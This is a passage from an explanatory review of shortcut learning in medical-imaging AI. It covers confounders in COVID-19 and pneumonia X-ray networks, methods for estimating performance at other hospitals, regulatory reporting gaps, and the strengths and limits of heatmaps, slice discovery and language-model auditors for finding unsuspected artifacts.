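The AUC of 0.76 on outside images may overstate what the networks had learned about the disease. Each dataset took its sick patients from different sources than its healthy ones, so the same misleading signal could appear in both datasets. DeGrave and colleagues found that the patient's position in the frame differed between the sick and healthy groups in a similar way in both datasets. In COVID-19 images the shoulders tended to be at the top edge, and moving a healthy patient's shoulders there raised the network's output. Other networks could identify patients' sex and the direction of the X-ray beam with AUCs of at least 0.949, both on images from the dataset they were trained on and on the other dataset, so a COVID-19 network could have used those features too.

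The researchers conclude that only a minority of the networks' performance came from real signs of COVID-19, because about half of it disappeared on outside data and shared confounders explain part of the rest. The second reason is an inference, since they did not measure how much of the remaining AUC came from shared signals. Their counts suggest that the direction of the X-ray beam is unlikely to be one of these confounders. In the first dataset, the beam entered from the front in 26% of the images in the COVID-19 repository and 40% of the others. In the Spanish data, the figures were 58% and 5%. A network that had learned the link between beam direction and COVID-19 in one dataset would have been misled in the other, which would have lowered the outside AUC. The patient's position is more likely to be a shared confounder.

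A test at another hospital can be misleading if its images have the same link between source and disease as the training data. A developer can prevent the most obvious form of this by testing at hospitals that each supply patients with and without the disease. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek recommend the same for any data used to build a model. The developer should score the model separately at each hospital, because pooling the hospitals' data could recreate the problem seen with the NIH and Mount Sinai. Differences between departments would remain, but matching patients within each hospital could reduce the recorded ones.

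### Estimating the loss without outside images

Many developers have no images from another hospital with the same diagnoses. Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization*, propose estimating the AUC there from the training data alone:

1. Train and test a network in the usual way to get its internal AUC.
2. Shuffle the pixels of every image at random, in a new order for each pass through the data. This destroys the anatomy but keeps the same number of dark and bright pixels.
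3. Train and test the same kind of network on the shuffled images.
4. Calculate the estimate as P_est = P_internal − P_shuffled + 0.5.

No doctor could make a diagnosis from a shuffled X-ray, so the method attributes any AUC above 0.5 on shuffled images to how the images were made and subtracts the excess. The researchers compared the estimates with actual results on outside data in 11 pairings of datasets, which also included heart recordings, lung sounds and hospital notes. The table shows five of these pairings. Small mismatches with the formula come from rounding.

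| Training data | Outside data | Internal AUC | Shuffled AUC | Estimated AUC | Actual outside AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR chest X-rays | CheXpert | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| CheXpert | MIMIC-CXR | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Public COVID-19 X-rays | Toronto hospitals | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Diagnostic CT, scarring and inflammation of the lung | CT for planning radiotherapy | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
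| PTB-XL heart recordings | LUDB heart recordings | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.70 |

Over all 11 pairings, the estimates were off by an average of 0.05, compared with 0.17 for the internal AUC. A constant guess of 0.70 would have been off by only 0.06, though choosing that number requires hindsight. The outside results all lay between 0.58 and 0.77, so they are not a demanding test of the formula. Where the actual loss was small, as in the move from CheXpert to MIMIC-CXR, the internal AUC was sometimes more accurate than the estimate.

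The method assumes that whatever a network learns from shuffled images will be useless elsewhere. Ong Ly and colleagues checked this by testing the shuffled-image networks on shuffled outside data, where the average AUC was 0.52. The assumption fails when the disease itself changes the overall brightness. Fluid around the lungs makes an X-ray whiter, for example, and the method would count that as an artifact. The method can also miss an artifact. If a technician places the same metal letter in one corner for sick patients and another corner for healthy ones, shuffling removes the difference, and the estimate will be too high. The researchers therefore warn that the estimate is not a lower bound.

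The shuffled AUC is more useful for flagging a possible problem in a dataset than for predicting how well a model will perform at other hospitals. An AUC of 0.80 on scrambled COVID-19 X-rays is a good reason to investigate the dataset. The test requires only one extra round of training and serves a similar purpose to the noise images that Mahmood and colleagues made from CT scans.

### Training on several hospitals and scanners

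Training on images from several hospitals has had mixed results, though it should help if models fail elsewhere because they have learned one hospital's habits. Ong Ly and colleagues found that a network trained on MIMIC-CXR had an AUC of 0.73 on CheXpert, while one trained on a mixture of MIMIC-CXR and ChestX-ray14 had an AUC of only 0.69. The mixture contained fewer than half as many images, which may explain part of the difference. They suspect that networks first recognise the source of an image and then apply the shortcuts that work for that source. They also cite a more successful COVID-19 project that trained on data from 20 hospitals and kept an AUC above 0.92 at independent sites.

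The pneumonia experiments suggest that the number of hospitals in the training data matters less than whether the disease is equally common in each hospital's images. When the rates were equal, the network's AUC was nearly the same on images from Indiana as on new images from the hospitals it was trained on.

The gains described earlier from fine-tuning pathology models to ignore stain and scanner extended to scanners left out of training. However, they don't establish how well such a model would diagnose patients at a new hospital.

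Scanner differences also affect products already on sale. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* (2026) examined the package inserts of 20 products approved in Japan. Only three reported results by scanner manufacturer, and none reported results for individual hospitals. One of the three products, a lung nodule detector, found 65% of nodules on General Electric scanners and 69% on Canon scanners. It produced between 1.3 and 2.0 false alarms per patient, depending on the scanner manufacturer.

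### What regulators ask for and what manufacturers publish

The US FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (January 2025) recommends what manufacturers should submit when they want to sell a device that uses AI, and covers the device's design, development, deployment and maintenance. Its recommendations are not binding, and in July 2026 it was still a draft marked "not for implementation". In August 2025, the FDA completed a narrower document, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, about changes that a manufacturer plans to make to an AI device after release.

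Regulators in the US, Canada and the UK have also published joint principles for machine learning in medical devices. Under these principles, according to Ong Ly and colleagues, developers should keep training and test data separate and consider the effects of the site and of how the data were acquired. The principles don't specify how to measure those effects, and the shuffling method is meant to provide a way to do so.

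Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026) explain in *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* that FDA approval or a European CE mark indicates that a product performs adequately for its intended use, not that it works equally well for every group of patients. The rules also don't require manufacturers to publish their evidence in a peer-reviewed journal.

Walston and colleagues found 545 published studies that tested 252 commercial radiology products on outside patients. More than half the products, 135, had a single study, and only nine had ten or more. The count excludes products with no published study, so these figures overstate how well the market as a whole has been tested. In about half the studies, at least one author had a direct relationship with the manufacturer. The search dates from November 2024, and newer products may have changed these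 figures.

A single study at a single hospital can't show whether a product depends on local habits, and an overall result can conceal a failure in part of the data. Walston and colleagues give a formula for the worst case:

S_min = 1 − (1 − S) / x,

where S is the overall sensitivity and x is the share of the diseased patients who belong to the group in question. The formula assumes that every missed case belongs to that group. They apply it to sex, age and ethnicity, but it works just as well for scanners. If a product finds 90% of all cases and one scanner supplied 20% of them, the sensitivity on that scanner could be as low as 50%.

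Only 77 of the 545 studies gave both the number of patients and the product's performance for groups defined by sex, age or ethnicity. Many studies are also too small for anyone to calculate reliable results for these groups afterwards. Of 21 datasets used to test tuberculosis detectors, 14 probably had too few patients to compare men with women. Splitting the patients by scanner or department would leave even fewer in each group.

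Academic studies are not much more thorough. Vásquez-Venegas, Wu and colleagues, in *Detecting and Mitigating the Clever Hans Effect in Medical Imaging* (2024), reviewed 173 papers and concluded that most machine-learning studies of medical images do not test for shortcut learning or report on it. The reviewers were looking for methods to detect and reduce the problem, so their conclusion is better read as a judgement of the field than as a measured rate.

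### Local trials and monitoring

A hospital that can't rely on published studies can test a product on its own patients in a silent trial. The product processes their current images, but the doctors treating them don't see its outputs. Staff compare the outputs with the final diagnoses. Unlike a public test set, a silent trial covers the hospital's current machines, software and habits, including those of individual departments.

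A local trial also shows whether the product's cutoff is suitable. Zech and colleagues chose a separate cutoff for each test set so that the network would detect 95% of the pneumonia cases there. A new hospital can do this only if it has its own images with known diagnoses. The networks' predicted risks were poorly calibrated on images from other hospitals. The calibration slope, which compares predicted risk with actual risk and is ideally 1, ranged from 0.047 for the Mount Sinai network on NIH images to 10.4 for the NIH network on Mount Sinai images. With an unchanged cutoff, a network could flag far too many or far too few patients at a new hospital, even if its AUC there was good.

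Results can also change within one institution. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, tested a COVID-19 network on two sets of chest X-rays from the same institution. The AUC was 0.76 on the set ending in February 2021 and 0.67 on the set ending in January 2022. The periods overlap, so time alone may not explain the difference, and the researchers also examined how much the result depended on how they divided the data. But a hospital that tested the network only once could have missed a drop of this size.

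Calculating the AUC during routine use takes time, because someone has to confirm the diagnoses, but the share of patients flagged is available every day. If a product usually flags 10% of patients and this rises to 25% on one scanner after a software update, staff have a reason to look at that scanner's images. A sudden rise across the whole hospital is harder to interpret, because it could also come from an outbreak of pneumonia.

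Unlike a silent trial, monitoring detects a fault only after the product has begun to influence care. Both methods can miss a shortcut that appears in the hospital's images as well as the training data, such as chest drains in patients already treated for a pneumothorax.

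## Whether any method finds an artifact nobody suspected

Dataset audits and controlled tests can only check for a specific artifact that someone already suspects. Testing a model on images from other hospitals can reveal a drop in AUC without a suspected artifact, but not what caused the drop. It is still unclear whether any method can help its users find an artifact they did not already suspect.

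### Beer and beans in knee X-rays

In 2024, Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling showed that a network can extract information from an image that nobody would think to look for. They trained networks on more than 25,000 knee X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a US research project, to predict whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. NDNR's *AI Shortcuts Create False Findings in Medical Imaging*, an item on a naturopathic news site, gives accuracies of 73% for beer and 63% for beans. These figures are hard to judge without knowing how many patients avoided each. If 60% of patients never ate refried beans, a program that always predicted avoidance would be right 60% of the time. But Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer* reports that the researchers rule out chance as the explanation.

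The researchers attribute the predictions from knee X-rays to shortcuts. *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, from their own institution, Dartmouth Health, mentions differences in X-ray equipment and clinical site markers. Popular Science adds the location of the equipment, and NDNR adds patient demographics. The networks could also learn to predict the year an X-ray was taken.

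A network may be able to predict beer drinking from a knee X-ray by recognising the clinic that took it. Suppose a northern and a southern clinic supply equal numbers of X-rays, and 30% of patients avoid beer in the north and 60% in the south. A network that recognises only the clinic can predict "drinks beer" for every northern patient and "avoids beer" for every southern one. It will be right for 70% of northern patients and 60% of southern ones, or 65% overall, compared with 55% for always predicting "drinks beer". The clinic is then a proxy, or stand-in, for the habit, and the X-ray machine can in turn be a proxy for the clinic. A dataset audit would rate beer drinking as detectable, even though the image shows only which machine was used.

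Attempts to remove the misleading signals were only marginally successful, Dartmouth Health reports. Extensive preprocessing and normalisation of the images did not stop the networks from using patterns invisible to people, according to ZME Science. Hill told Dartmouth Health that when the researchers stopped a network from learning one misleading signal, it learned another that it had previously ignored.

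### Why the list of suspects stays open

Hill's observation also complicates controlled tests. Suppose a metal letter and the grain of the image both reveal which hospital took the image, and either is enough to push a model's output to its maximum. Removing only one of them leaves the output unchanged, so a tester who changes one factor at a time would miss both. The earlier example of the ruler and the clinic has the opposite problem, because neither predicts the diagnosis alone. To cover both cases, a tester would have to try every combination of factors, and 20 factors have more than a million combinations.

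Some signals also come from data the developer has never seen. Cajas and colleagues warn that shortcuts in a large pretrained network can carry over to many later tasks. A developer who builds a classifier on such a network could audit every image in their own dataset and still miss a signal the network learned during pretraining.

Checking a longer list of suspected artifacts also produces more false alarms. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism*, a paper on how people talk about AI, points out that image networks can find patterns even in random numbers. Testing on held-out images guards against this, but less so when an auditor checks many attributes on the same images. If 100 attributes have no real link to the diagnosis, an auditor who flags every one with a p-value below 0.05 will raise about five false alarms.

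The usual correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.0005 for 100 attributes. This makes real artifacts easier to miss. If a ruler appears in 30% of 200 malignant images and 20% of 200 benign ones, the p-value is about 0.02, so the corrected test does not flag it. With the same percentages, the auditor would need about 900 images in total to flag it. G-AUDIT ranks attributes instead of testing each against a threshold, but the auditor still has to decide how far down the ranking to look.

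### Planted artifacts

In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues tested whether explanations of a model can reveal an artifact its user doesn't know about. In their example, an engineer receives a finished model for detecting knee arthritis and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital's tag in the X-rays.

The researchers trained such models on hand X-rays labelled with one of five stages of growth, knee X-rays graded for arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. They altered the training images of one class by adding a hospital's tag or a pair of vertical stripes, or by blurring the background. The spurious score then separated flawed models, which relied on one of these artifacts, from sound ones.

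They made heatmaps with four methods and compared them by structural similarity, a measure of how alike two pictures look. Identical pictures score 1 and unrelated ones score close to 0. The paper treats 0.2–0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5–0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. It uses three measures:

- **Known-signal detection** compares a flawed model's map of an image containing the artifact with an ideal map that marks only the artifact. A high value means that the map points to the artifact when the user already knows what to look for.
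- **Cause for concern** compares the maps of flawed and sound models for images without the artifact. A high value means that the flawed model's maps look normal, so the user has no reason to be suspicious.
- **False alarm** compares the maps of flawed and sound models for images with the artifact. A high value means that a sound model looks as suspicious as a flawed one. A variant compares the sound model's map with the ideal map.

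The table shows the range over the four heatmap methods for the hand X-rays.

| Comparison | Tag | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| Known signal: flawed model and ideal map | 0.65–0.81 | 0.13–0.21 |
| False alarm: sound and flawed models | 0.51–0.68 | 0.47–0.51 |
| False alarm variant: sound model and ideal map | 0.46–0.61 | – |
| Cause for concern: sound and flawed models | 0.35–0.75 | 0.24–0.64 |

The maps matched the tag fairly well for both the flawed models and the sound models, which ignored the tag. The two groups differed by only 0.09 to 0.21, depending on the method. On the dog photographs, the simplest method even marked the tag more strongly in sound models (0.76) than in flawed ones (0.71). A map that highlights a hospital tag is therefore weak evidence that the model uses the tag.

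Guided backpropagation, which passes only positive gradients back through the network, matched the tag best but also produced the most false alarms. Adebayo and colleagues cite earlier research in which maps from such methods hardly depended on the network's higher layers. These maps mostly follow conspicuous features of the picture, such as a bright tag.

All four methods performed poorly on blur. The flawed models' maps looked more like those of sound models than like a map of the blurred background. This gap is serious for medical imaging because a scanner can change the sharpness or grain of the whole image.

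The cause-for-concern results are harder to interpret. For the tag, three of the four methods scored between 0.35 and 0.39, so the maps of flawed and sound models looked quite different even on images without the tag. But an engineer can't make this comparison because they have only one model. Two sound models trained from different starting points would also produce somewhat different maps, and the measure does not show how much of the difference comes from the flaw.

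### Concepts and influential images

Adebayo and colleagues also tested two other kinds of explanation. One, concept activation, measures whether a model's output depends on a concept the user chooses. The user collects images that show the concept, such as hospital tags, and the method finds the direction in the network's internal values that separates these images from others. It then measures how the output for a given class changes along this direction.

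The method detected the models' reliance on the tag or the stripes when the researchers tested those as concepts, but it did not reliably detect reliance on the blur even when they tested for it. When they tested only anatomical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, they found no significant difference between flawed and sound models, so these tests did not reveal the artifacts.

ACE cuts images into segments and groups similar ones, so nobody has to choose the concepts. In the researchers' trial, the segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and was ineffective for stripes and blur. An automatic search can only find artifacts that its first step separates from the rest of the image.

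The remaining kind of explanation ranks the training images by their influence on the model's output for a particular image. If the most influential images for a tagged X-ray also have tags, the model may rely on the tag. The user still has to pick a tagged X-ray and notice the pattern. A common quality check for these rankings measures the share of the most influential images that belong to the same class as the image being explained. This check can mislead, because the share rose in flawed models and made them look more trustworthy.

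### What 200 users noticed

Adebayo and colleagues recruited 200 participants to test whether people could use the explanations. About half had trained a machine-learning model. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers told only one of the two groups about possible misleading signals. The table shows the median ratings.

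| Explanation shown | Sound model, uninformed | Sound model, informed | Flawed model, uninformed | Flawed model, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

No explanation led participants to reject the flawed model unless they had been told what might be wrong with it. Among those who had been told, only participants shown concept scores rejected it, not those shown heatmaps.

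Uninformed participants still rated the flawed model lower when they had an explanation, giving it a median of 3 with any kind and 4 with none. With influential images, they also gave the sound model a 3, so this kind of explanation only made them more cautious in general. Heatmaps and concept scores lowered the rating of the flawed model relative to the sound one. A hospital might order further tests if its staff had such doubts, but the study did not measure this.

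The participants judged dog photographs, so the results may not apply to radiologists judging X-rays. A radiologist would know that a hospital tag doesn't indicate bone age, but has no special training in spotting unusual noise patterns.

People have found artifacts with heatmaps, including the photographer's tag on the horse pictures. But these successes can't show how reliable the method is, because nobody can count the artifacts that heatmaps failed to reveal. Success also depends on which images the user inspects. Adebayo and colleagues explain that the image usually has to contain the artifact, and the map has to explain the output for the class linked with it. If 2% of test images contain the artifact and a user inspects maps for 50 random images, there is a 36% chance that none of them contain it.

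### Information that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues argue in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) that an explanation may contain information about a flaw even when a user fails to notice it. They also criticise the earlier measures, reporting that known-signal detection scored 0.965 for random noise, compared with 1.000 for ideal heatmaps. Adebayo and colleagues had found a similarity close to 0 between random images, so the measure seems to depend heavily on how researchers prepare the maps.

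Cardozo and colleagues replaced the human user with a classifier:

1. For each artifact, they trained 100 flawed and 100 sound models from different random starting points.
2. They made explanations with 70 models of each kind and trained a classifier to tell from a single explanation whether the model was flawed.
3. They tested the classifier on explanations from the other 60 models, using new images.

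The score is the classifier's accuracy, and guessing gives 50%. It has a basis in information theory. With equal numbers of flawed and sound models, one bit of information settles which kind a model is. The lowest possible average loss of the classifier, in bits, is

loss = 1 − D,

where D is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the explanations of flawed and sound models. D is 0 if the two sets of explanations are indistinguishable and 1 if they never overlap. Real classifiers fall short of the lowest possible loss, so the researchers report accuracy instead. An accuracy of 80% still implies that an explanation contains at least 0.28 bits about whether the model is flawed.

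The experiments used toy images and three artifacts: a small square in the corner, a vertical stripe, and noise over the whole image. On dSprites, a set of simple flat shapes, accuracy with heatmaps was 80% for the square, 83% for the stripe and 72% for the noise. Accuracy with influential training images was higher, at 80–89%. On 3dshapes, a set of rendered solid objects, accuracy with heatmaps was 99–100%.

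The classifier also succeeded where a person would see nothing odd. For heatmaps of images that neither contained the artifact nor belonged to the class linked with it, the classifier was at least 98% accurate on 3dshapes, but only 59–69% accurate on dSprites. These results partly answer Adebayo and colleagues by showing that heatmaps can contain traces of a flaw even when the artifact is absent from the image.

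But the classifier was trained on models with the same artifact as the test models, so it could learn the traces of that particular stripe or square. A developer who doesn't suspect an artifact has no such models to train a classifier on. A harder test would be to train the classifier on models that rely on squares and stripes, then check whether it recognises models that rely on noise. If that worked, developers could build one detector from many planted artifacts and apply it to new models. Medical images would be a further challenge, because hearts and lungs vary much more than the shapes in these datasets.

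### Grouping a model's errors

Slice discovery starts from a model's mistakes instead of its explanations. A slice is a group of images that share some property, such as pneumothorax patients without a chest drain. The method looks for slices on which the model performs unusually badly:

1. Run the model on labelled images that it did not train on, and record which ones it gets wrong.
2. Compute an embedding of each image. Similar images have similar embeddings.
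3. Search for groups of images that are close together and have a high error rate.
4. Show examples from each group to a person, who tries to work out what they have in common.

Suppose a test set has 1,000 patients with a pneumothorax, 800 with a drain and 200 without. If the model misses 10% of those with drains (80 patients) and half of those without (100 patients), patients without drains make up 20% of the cases but 56% of the missed ones. If the embedding separates images with and without drains, the search can find this group even though the images aren't labeled for drains. The search automates part of a radiologist's review of the ChestX-ray14 network's mistakes.

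Slice discovery needs some images that show the artifact without the diagnosis, or the diagnosis without the artifact. If every pneumothorax patient in the test set had a drain and nobody else did, a model that detected only drains would make no mistakes, and the method would have no errors to group. In the public KAU-BCMD breast X-rays, image dimensions predict the label almost perfectly. Slice discovery therefore works best for moderately strong shortcuts and fails when the artifact predicts the label perfectly.

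A group can also have a high error rate by chance. If the true error rate is 10% everywhere, about two out of 50 groups of 20 images will have an error rate of 25% or more. An algorithm that searches for groups with many errors will find even more of them. The developer can check a suspicious group by collecting new images of the same kind and measuring the error rate again.

A high error rate in a group does not prove that an artifact is responsible, because the cases may just be harder to diagnose. The person who inspects the group must also recognise what its images share. They would easily spot missing tubes but might never notice a difference in scanner noise.

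### A language model as auditor

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, gave the task of recognising artifacts to a language model. The researchers, from the company Goodfire, used a sparse autoencoder to split the internal values of RAD-DINO, a network for chest X-rays, into separate features. RAD-DINO describes each small patch of an X-ray with 768 numbers, z. The autoencoder learns to rebuild them as

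z ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …,

where each d is a fixed pattern of 768 numbers and each a gives the strength of that pattern in the patch. It could choose from 12,288 patterns but use only 64 of them for any one patch. This limit encourages each pattern, or feature, to represent something specific, such as a tube or a rib.

For the audit, Fel and colleagues took 1,152 X-rays from CheXpert, half showing a pneumothorax and a drain and half showing neither. They kept the 120 features that best separated the two groups. For each feature, they gave the language model Claude Opus 5.5 the five X-rays in which the feature was strongest, with the relevant areas highlighted. The model rated from 0 to 10 how clearly the feature was a misleading cue rather than a sign of pneumothorax, and the researchers kept features that scored at least 8.

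They tried two sets of instructions. In the first, they told the language model that every pneumothorax patient in the data had a drain, and it selected 24 features that marked drains or tubes. In the second, they didn't mention drains, and it selected 38 features, including 18 of the 24. With these general instructions, the language model described one feature as a chest drain and scored it 9. It also picked out heart monitor electrodes, text and side markers at the top of the image, and black padding at the bottom.

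This comes closer to finding an unsuspected artifact than the experiments with heatmaps, but the auditor still had considerable help. The general instructions described the study as being about shortcut learning and listed examples of misleading cues: medical devices (a category that includes drains), image borders, text, and signs of acquisition and positioning. The language model had also probably read about chest drains in training, since they are a standard example of a shortcut in chest X-rays.

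The choice of images also helped, because drains matched the diagnosis perfectly. Features that responded to drains were therefore bound to rank high among those that separated the diagnoses. In a dataset with a weaker link, they might not have been among the 120 features listed.

Fel and colleagues then used the selected features to reduce a classifier's reliance on misleading cues. They measured accuracy in four groups, defined by whether a pneumothorax and a drain were present, and reported the lowest of the four accuracies. Ordinary training on the confounded data gave 33.3%, and training on balanced data gave 56.0%. With the features chosen under the general instructions, some versions of their method matched or exceeded the balanced result.

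However, the repair required drain labels, which a developer who did not suspect drains would not have. The researchers needed the labels to calculate the direction to suppress, using 600 X-rays with equal numbers of patients with and without drains for each diagnosis. They also needed them to choose the method's settings, which they did by measuring accuracy in the four groups of validation patients. The accuracies are imprecise too, because each test group had only 25 patients. A result of 56% is compatible with a true accuracy from about 37% to 73%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing.

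The 38 features could include many that the classifier does not use, and the experiment had only one known artifact to check them against. The language model judged highlighted areas in five pictures, so it would have as much trouble as a person detecting a faint noise pattern that covers the whole image. The approach is still promising for visible artifacts because a program can inspect thousands of features that no radiologist would have time to review.

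### A blind test

In a convincing test, the auditors would not know what they were looking for. One team would plant artifacts in the training data of some medical models but not others, then use the spurious score to confirm which models relied on an artifact. The auditors, a separate team, would receive the models with ordinary test images and metadata, but would not know how many models were flawed, which ones, or what kinds of artifact to expect.

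The artifacts should differ in the ways that have mattered so far. Some should be visible objects in one place, and others changes in noise, blur or framing. Some should match the diagnosis perfectly and others only loosely, and a few should matter only in combination. If the auditor is a language model, the organisers should invent artifacts that do not appear in published papers, and they should not list categories in its instructions that reveal the answer.

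The auditors would have to describe the artifact well enough for someone else to add it to new images or remove it. A controlled test would then show whether the model's outputs changed as the auditors predicted. The same test would show whether an unexpected finding in an untouched model was a false alarm or a real artifact that the organisers had missed.

The results should include the share of planted artifacts found, separately for each kind, and the number of false alarms per sound model. A comparison group should audit the same models without the method, because experienced people may find some artifacts just by looking at the images. The test would also have to be fairly large, because a method that found all 30 planted artifacts in a test could still miss almost one in ten of the same kinds in the long run.

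Even a method that did well would have been tested only on artifacts that the organisers could imagine. They could reduce this problem by including real models whose artifacts were discovered only after release, and giving the auditors only the information available before the discovery. They would have to exclude from that part of the test any language model trained on text about the discovery.

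## When a non-clinical signal counts as an error

Audits, heatmaps and controlled tests all produce associations, and someone has to decide which associations are errors. G-AUDIT leaves that decision to medical experts, who can disagree because they apply different standards.

Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, examined 287 machine-learning papers to see why researchers objected to the correlations they called spurious. In statistics the word means that neither variable causes the other, but only 12 papers (4%) used a causal criterion. The most common objection, in 44% of the papers, was that the correlation would not hold in new data. Others were that it was irrelevant to the task (36%), that it was harmful (28%) or that a person would not use it (18%). Some papers raised more than one objection. All four apply to the metal side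 markers that influenced the pneumonia networks of Zech and colleagues, so the choice of standard makes no difference there, but in other cases it determines whether a signal counts as an error.

### Three tests of a fault

Three of these standards can serve as tests of a signal in a medical image:

- **Causal test:** the signal is a fault if the disease does not cause it.
- **Stability test:** it is a fault if its link with the diagnosis will not hold where the system is used.
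- **Harm test:** it is a fault if relying on it harms some patients.

The other two standards are less useful here. Relevance depends on how one defines the task, and banning signals that people would not use would also exclude real signs of disease that doctors cannot see.

| Signal | Does the disease cause it? | Will the link hold? | Who may come to harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site signature of a hospital with more disease | No | Only while its patients and equipment stay the same | Sick patients at hospitals with less disease |
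| Portable X-ray machine | Partly, because the sickest patients can't stand | Only while staff reserve it for the sickest | Patients with early pneumonia who can still walk |
| Chest drain | Only through diagnosis and treatment | Almost everywhere | Patients whose pneumothorax nobody has noticed |

The chest drain shows how far the tests can conflict. It passes the stability test and, on a literal reading, the causal test, since a pneumothorax leads to a diagnosis, which leads to a drain. One could tighten the causal test to count only the disease's effects on the body before treatment. But the clearest objection to relying on the drain is the harm to patients without one, who most need the diagnosis and on whom the ChestX-ray14 network did much worse.

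### The case for keeping a stable signal

A correlation can be useful without being causal. Bell and Wang give the example of bright nights and large tides. Both depend on the phase of the moon and neither causes the other, but someone who measured a night's brightness could predict the tide fairly well. They also point out that no correlation holds under all possible conditions. A rule that rejected every signal that might fail somewhere would leave a model with nothing to use.

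Doctors take into account how common a disease is among their patients. Suppose a pattern is four times as common in malignant moles as in benign ones. By Bayes' rule, seeing the pattern multiplies the odds of cancer by four. At clinic A from the earlier example, where 40% of the photographed moles are malignant, the risk rises to 73%. At clinic B, where 5% are malignant, it rises to only 17%. A model that ignored the clinic and used the overall rate of 22.5% would give both patients a risk of 54%, which is too low at clinic A and about three times the correct figure at clinic B. Recognising the clinic from its camera would correct both errors.

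### The case against

The correction fails if clinic B buys the camera that clinic A uses. The model's output for the same mole then jumps from 17% to 73%, although nothing about the patient has changed.

A safer design gives the software the clinic's malignancy rate as a number and uses Bayes' rule to combine it with an output based only on the mole. This produces the same 73% and 17%, keeps working when the camera changes, and lets staff update the rate. Doctors can also see that the output already includes the rate. Otherwise they might count it twice, as in the simulation that Badgeley and co-workers ran on hip fractures. The benefit of knowing the disease rate is therefore a weak reason to let a model infer it from the camera.

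Even a correct rate can be harmful. With a cutoff of 20%, the software would flag the patient at clinic A but not the one at clinic B, so it would miss every cancer at clinic B whose only sign was this pattern.

The same conflict can arise between groups of patients. *Deep Learning Estimation of Forced Expiratory Volume in One Second/Forced Vital Capacity* describes a network that detects narrowed airways in chest X-rays. Its sensitivity was 32 percentage points lower in Asian patients than in White patients, and its specificity was 14 points higher. Sensitivity was also 46 points lower at ages 18 to 44 than at ages 65 to 74. Narrowed airways were less common in the Asian and younger patients in the data, so the network may have learned to give these groups lower outputs. Milder disease in these groups could also explain part of the gap. Lowering the cutoff for these groups would identify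 more of the patients who have narrowed airways, but also cause more false alarms.

### A shortcut made of real biology

A shortcut does not have to involve an artifact. Muhammad Dawood, Fayyaz Minhas and co-workers at the University of Warwick studied models that predict biomarkers, such as gene mutations, from stained tumour slides. Doctors use biomarkers to choose treatments and normally measure them with molecular tests. The study, published in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* in 2026, covered 8,221 patients with breast, colorectal, lung or endometrial cancer.

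The University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology* reports that the models were just over 80% accurate on certain tasks. Tumour grade alone, a pathologist's rating of how abnormal the tumour looks, gave about 75% accuracy. The models' accuracy fell substantially within groups of similar patients, such as those with high-grade breast cancer.

One of the study's examples is a mutation in the BRAF gene, which often occurs together with microsatellite instability (MSI), a build-up of errors in repetitive stretches of DNA. A model can learn to recognise MSI and predict a BRAF mutation whenever it is present. Suppose 200 of 1,000 tumours have MSI, and the mutation is present in 100 of those 200 and in 40 of the other 800. A model that detects only MSI finds 100 of the 140 mutations and wrongly predicts one in another 100 tumours. Its AUC is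 0.80 overall but 0.5 within each group.

As with matched patients, a fall in accuracy within groups does not prove that a model uses a shortcut. According to The Pathologist's *Are AI Models Cheating in Biomarker Predictions?* (2026), the researchers compared real models with an ideal one that uses only the biomarker's own effects on the tissue. If a mutation makes tumours more abnormal, a high grade is one of those effects, so even the ideal model would lose accuracy when tested only on high-grade tumours.

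Testing on slides from another hospital may not expose this kind of shortcut, because BRAF mutations and MSI could occur together there too. The harm depends on how doctors use the result. Some patients could get the wrong drug if the model replaces the molecular test. If doctors use the model only to choose whose tissue goes to the laboratory first, the molecular test can correct its false alarms. The Warwick researchers accept using models for purposes such as triage and research, but not as a replacement for molecular testing. They also want developers to compare their models with simple clinical measures such as grade, which would show how little some models add.

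### Acquisition settings and race

The causal test is hardest to apply when nobody knows what the signal is. Networks can identify patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays, which doctors can't do. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* found that differences in build did not explain this. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and the networks still reached 0.92 to 0.99 among patients with similar body-mass indexes.

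Part of the signal may come from how hospitals take the images. According to *RadDiff* (2026), William Lotter found that acquisition factors make patients of some races look less abnormal to a model, which then misses their disease. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* defines underdiagnosis as falsely declaring a patient healthy, which can leave a sick person untreated.

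The direction of the X-ray beam is one such factor. In the data used in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, the beam entered from the front in 75.9% of images of White patients, 72.1% for Asian patients, 68.9% for Black patients and 66.1% for Hispanic patients. These differences are too small to explain how well networks recognise race, because a rule using only the beam's direction to tell White from Black patients would have an AUC of 0.54.

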